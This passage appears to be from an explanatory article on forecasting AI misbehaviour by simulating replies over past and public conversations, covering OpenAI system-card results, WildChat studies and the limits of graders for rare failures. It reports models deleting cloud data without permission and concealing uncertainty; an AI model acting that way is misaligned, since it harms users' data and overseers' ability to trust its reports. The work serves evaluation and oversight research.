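The near-perfect result with the judge did not hold for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, reports that the simulated endings won only 42% of the time when Sol itself was the judge. The model in the sessions had also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to a sharper judge alone. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of Sol, it saw increases of similar size. OpenAI doesn't give the figures,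 but this check compares the simulation with live behaviour in the setting where simulation is hardest.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) assembled it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the models' live rates.

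Predictions based on WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would show less of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is good enough for a first impression of which failures are common, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

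In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and live rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. Errors for six behaviours involving agents and tools averaged 37 times those for the rest, though a few extreme ratios probably account for much of that average. The larger errors are easy to explain, since the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled contain no more than two user messages. In 3%, the user only says hello.

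Outside researchers usually can't read a model's reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for the misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, because it is hard to tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their replies misaligned. Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented conversations, ranked 11 of the same models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri's conversations are simulated too, so this doesn't show that either ranking matches live behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may reflect the models' general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

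### What a match with the live rate leaves open

The same grader scored the simulated and the live replies, so its mistakes affect both rates. When behaviours are this rare, the two rates can agree and both be wrong. Suppose 5 replies in 100,000 are harmful, and the grader catches them all but also flags one in every 10,000 acceptable replies. It then flags about 15 replies in 100,000 in both the simulation and live use, and two-thirds of those are acceptable. If the next model gives twice as many harmful replies, the flagged rate rises only to about 20 in 100,000. OpenAI validated its graders beforehand, but it acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

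The simulations can't reliably detect very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but they haven't tried this in the study.

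The method also simulates only one reply, so it can't show how a user reacts to the new model. It would therefore miss harm that builds up over many rounds, like the delusional spirals in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several rounds brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. Their breakdown of the errors is also somewhat reassuring. Replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own, which include its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is weak evidence about a model that people use in an entirely new way.

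When OpenAI tried to make forecasting routine, it published estimates for GPT-5.5 based on GPT-5.4's conversations. By the time it released GPT-5.6 Sol, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's live rates. It could only simulate GPT-5.5 again, using GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, but these errors reflect the accuracy of the simulated environment rather than of the original forecast. Keeping a working copy of the old simulation and its graders until the live results are in would make it possible to check the forecast itself.

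OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the method again and reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can read the forecasts but can't check them against live use, because only OpenAI has the traffic. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi welcomes the attention to ordinary use but complains that changes of method mean many figures can't be compared with those in earlier cards. A real replication would need another company with its own users, or auditors whom OpenAI lets run the frozen graders on its live conversations.
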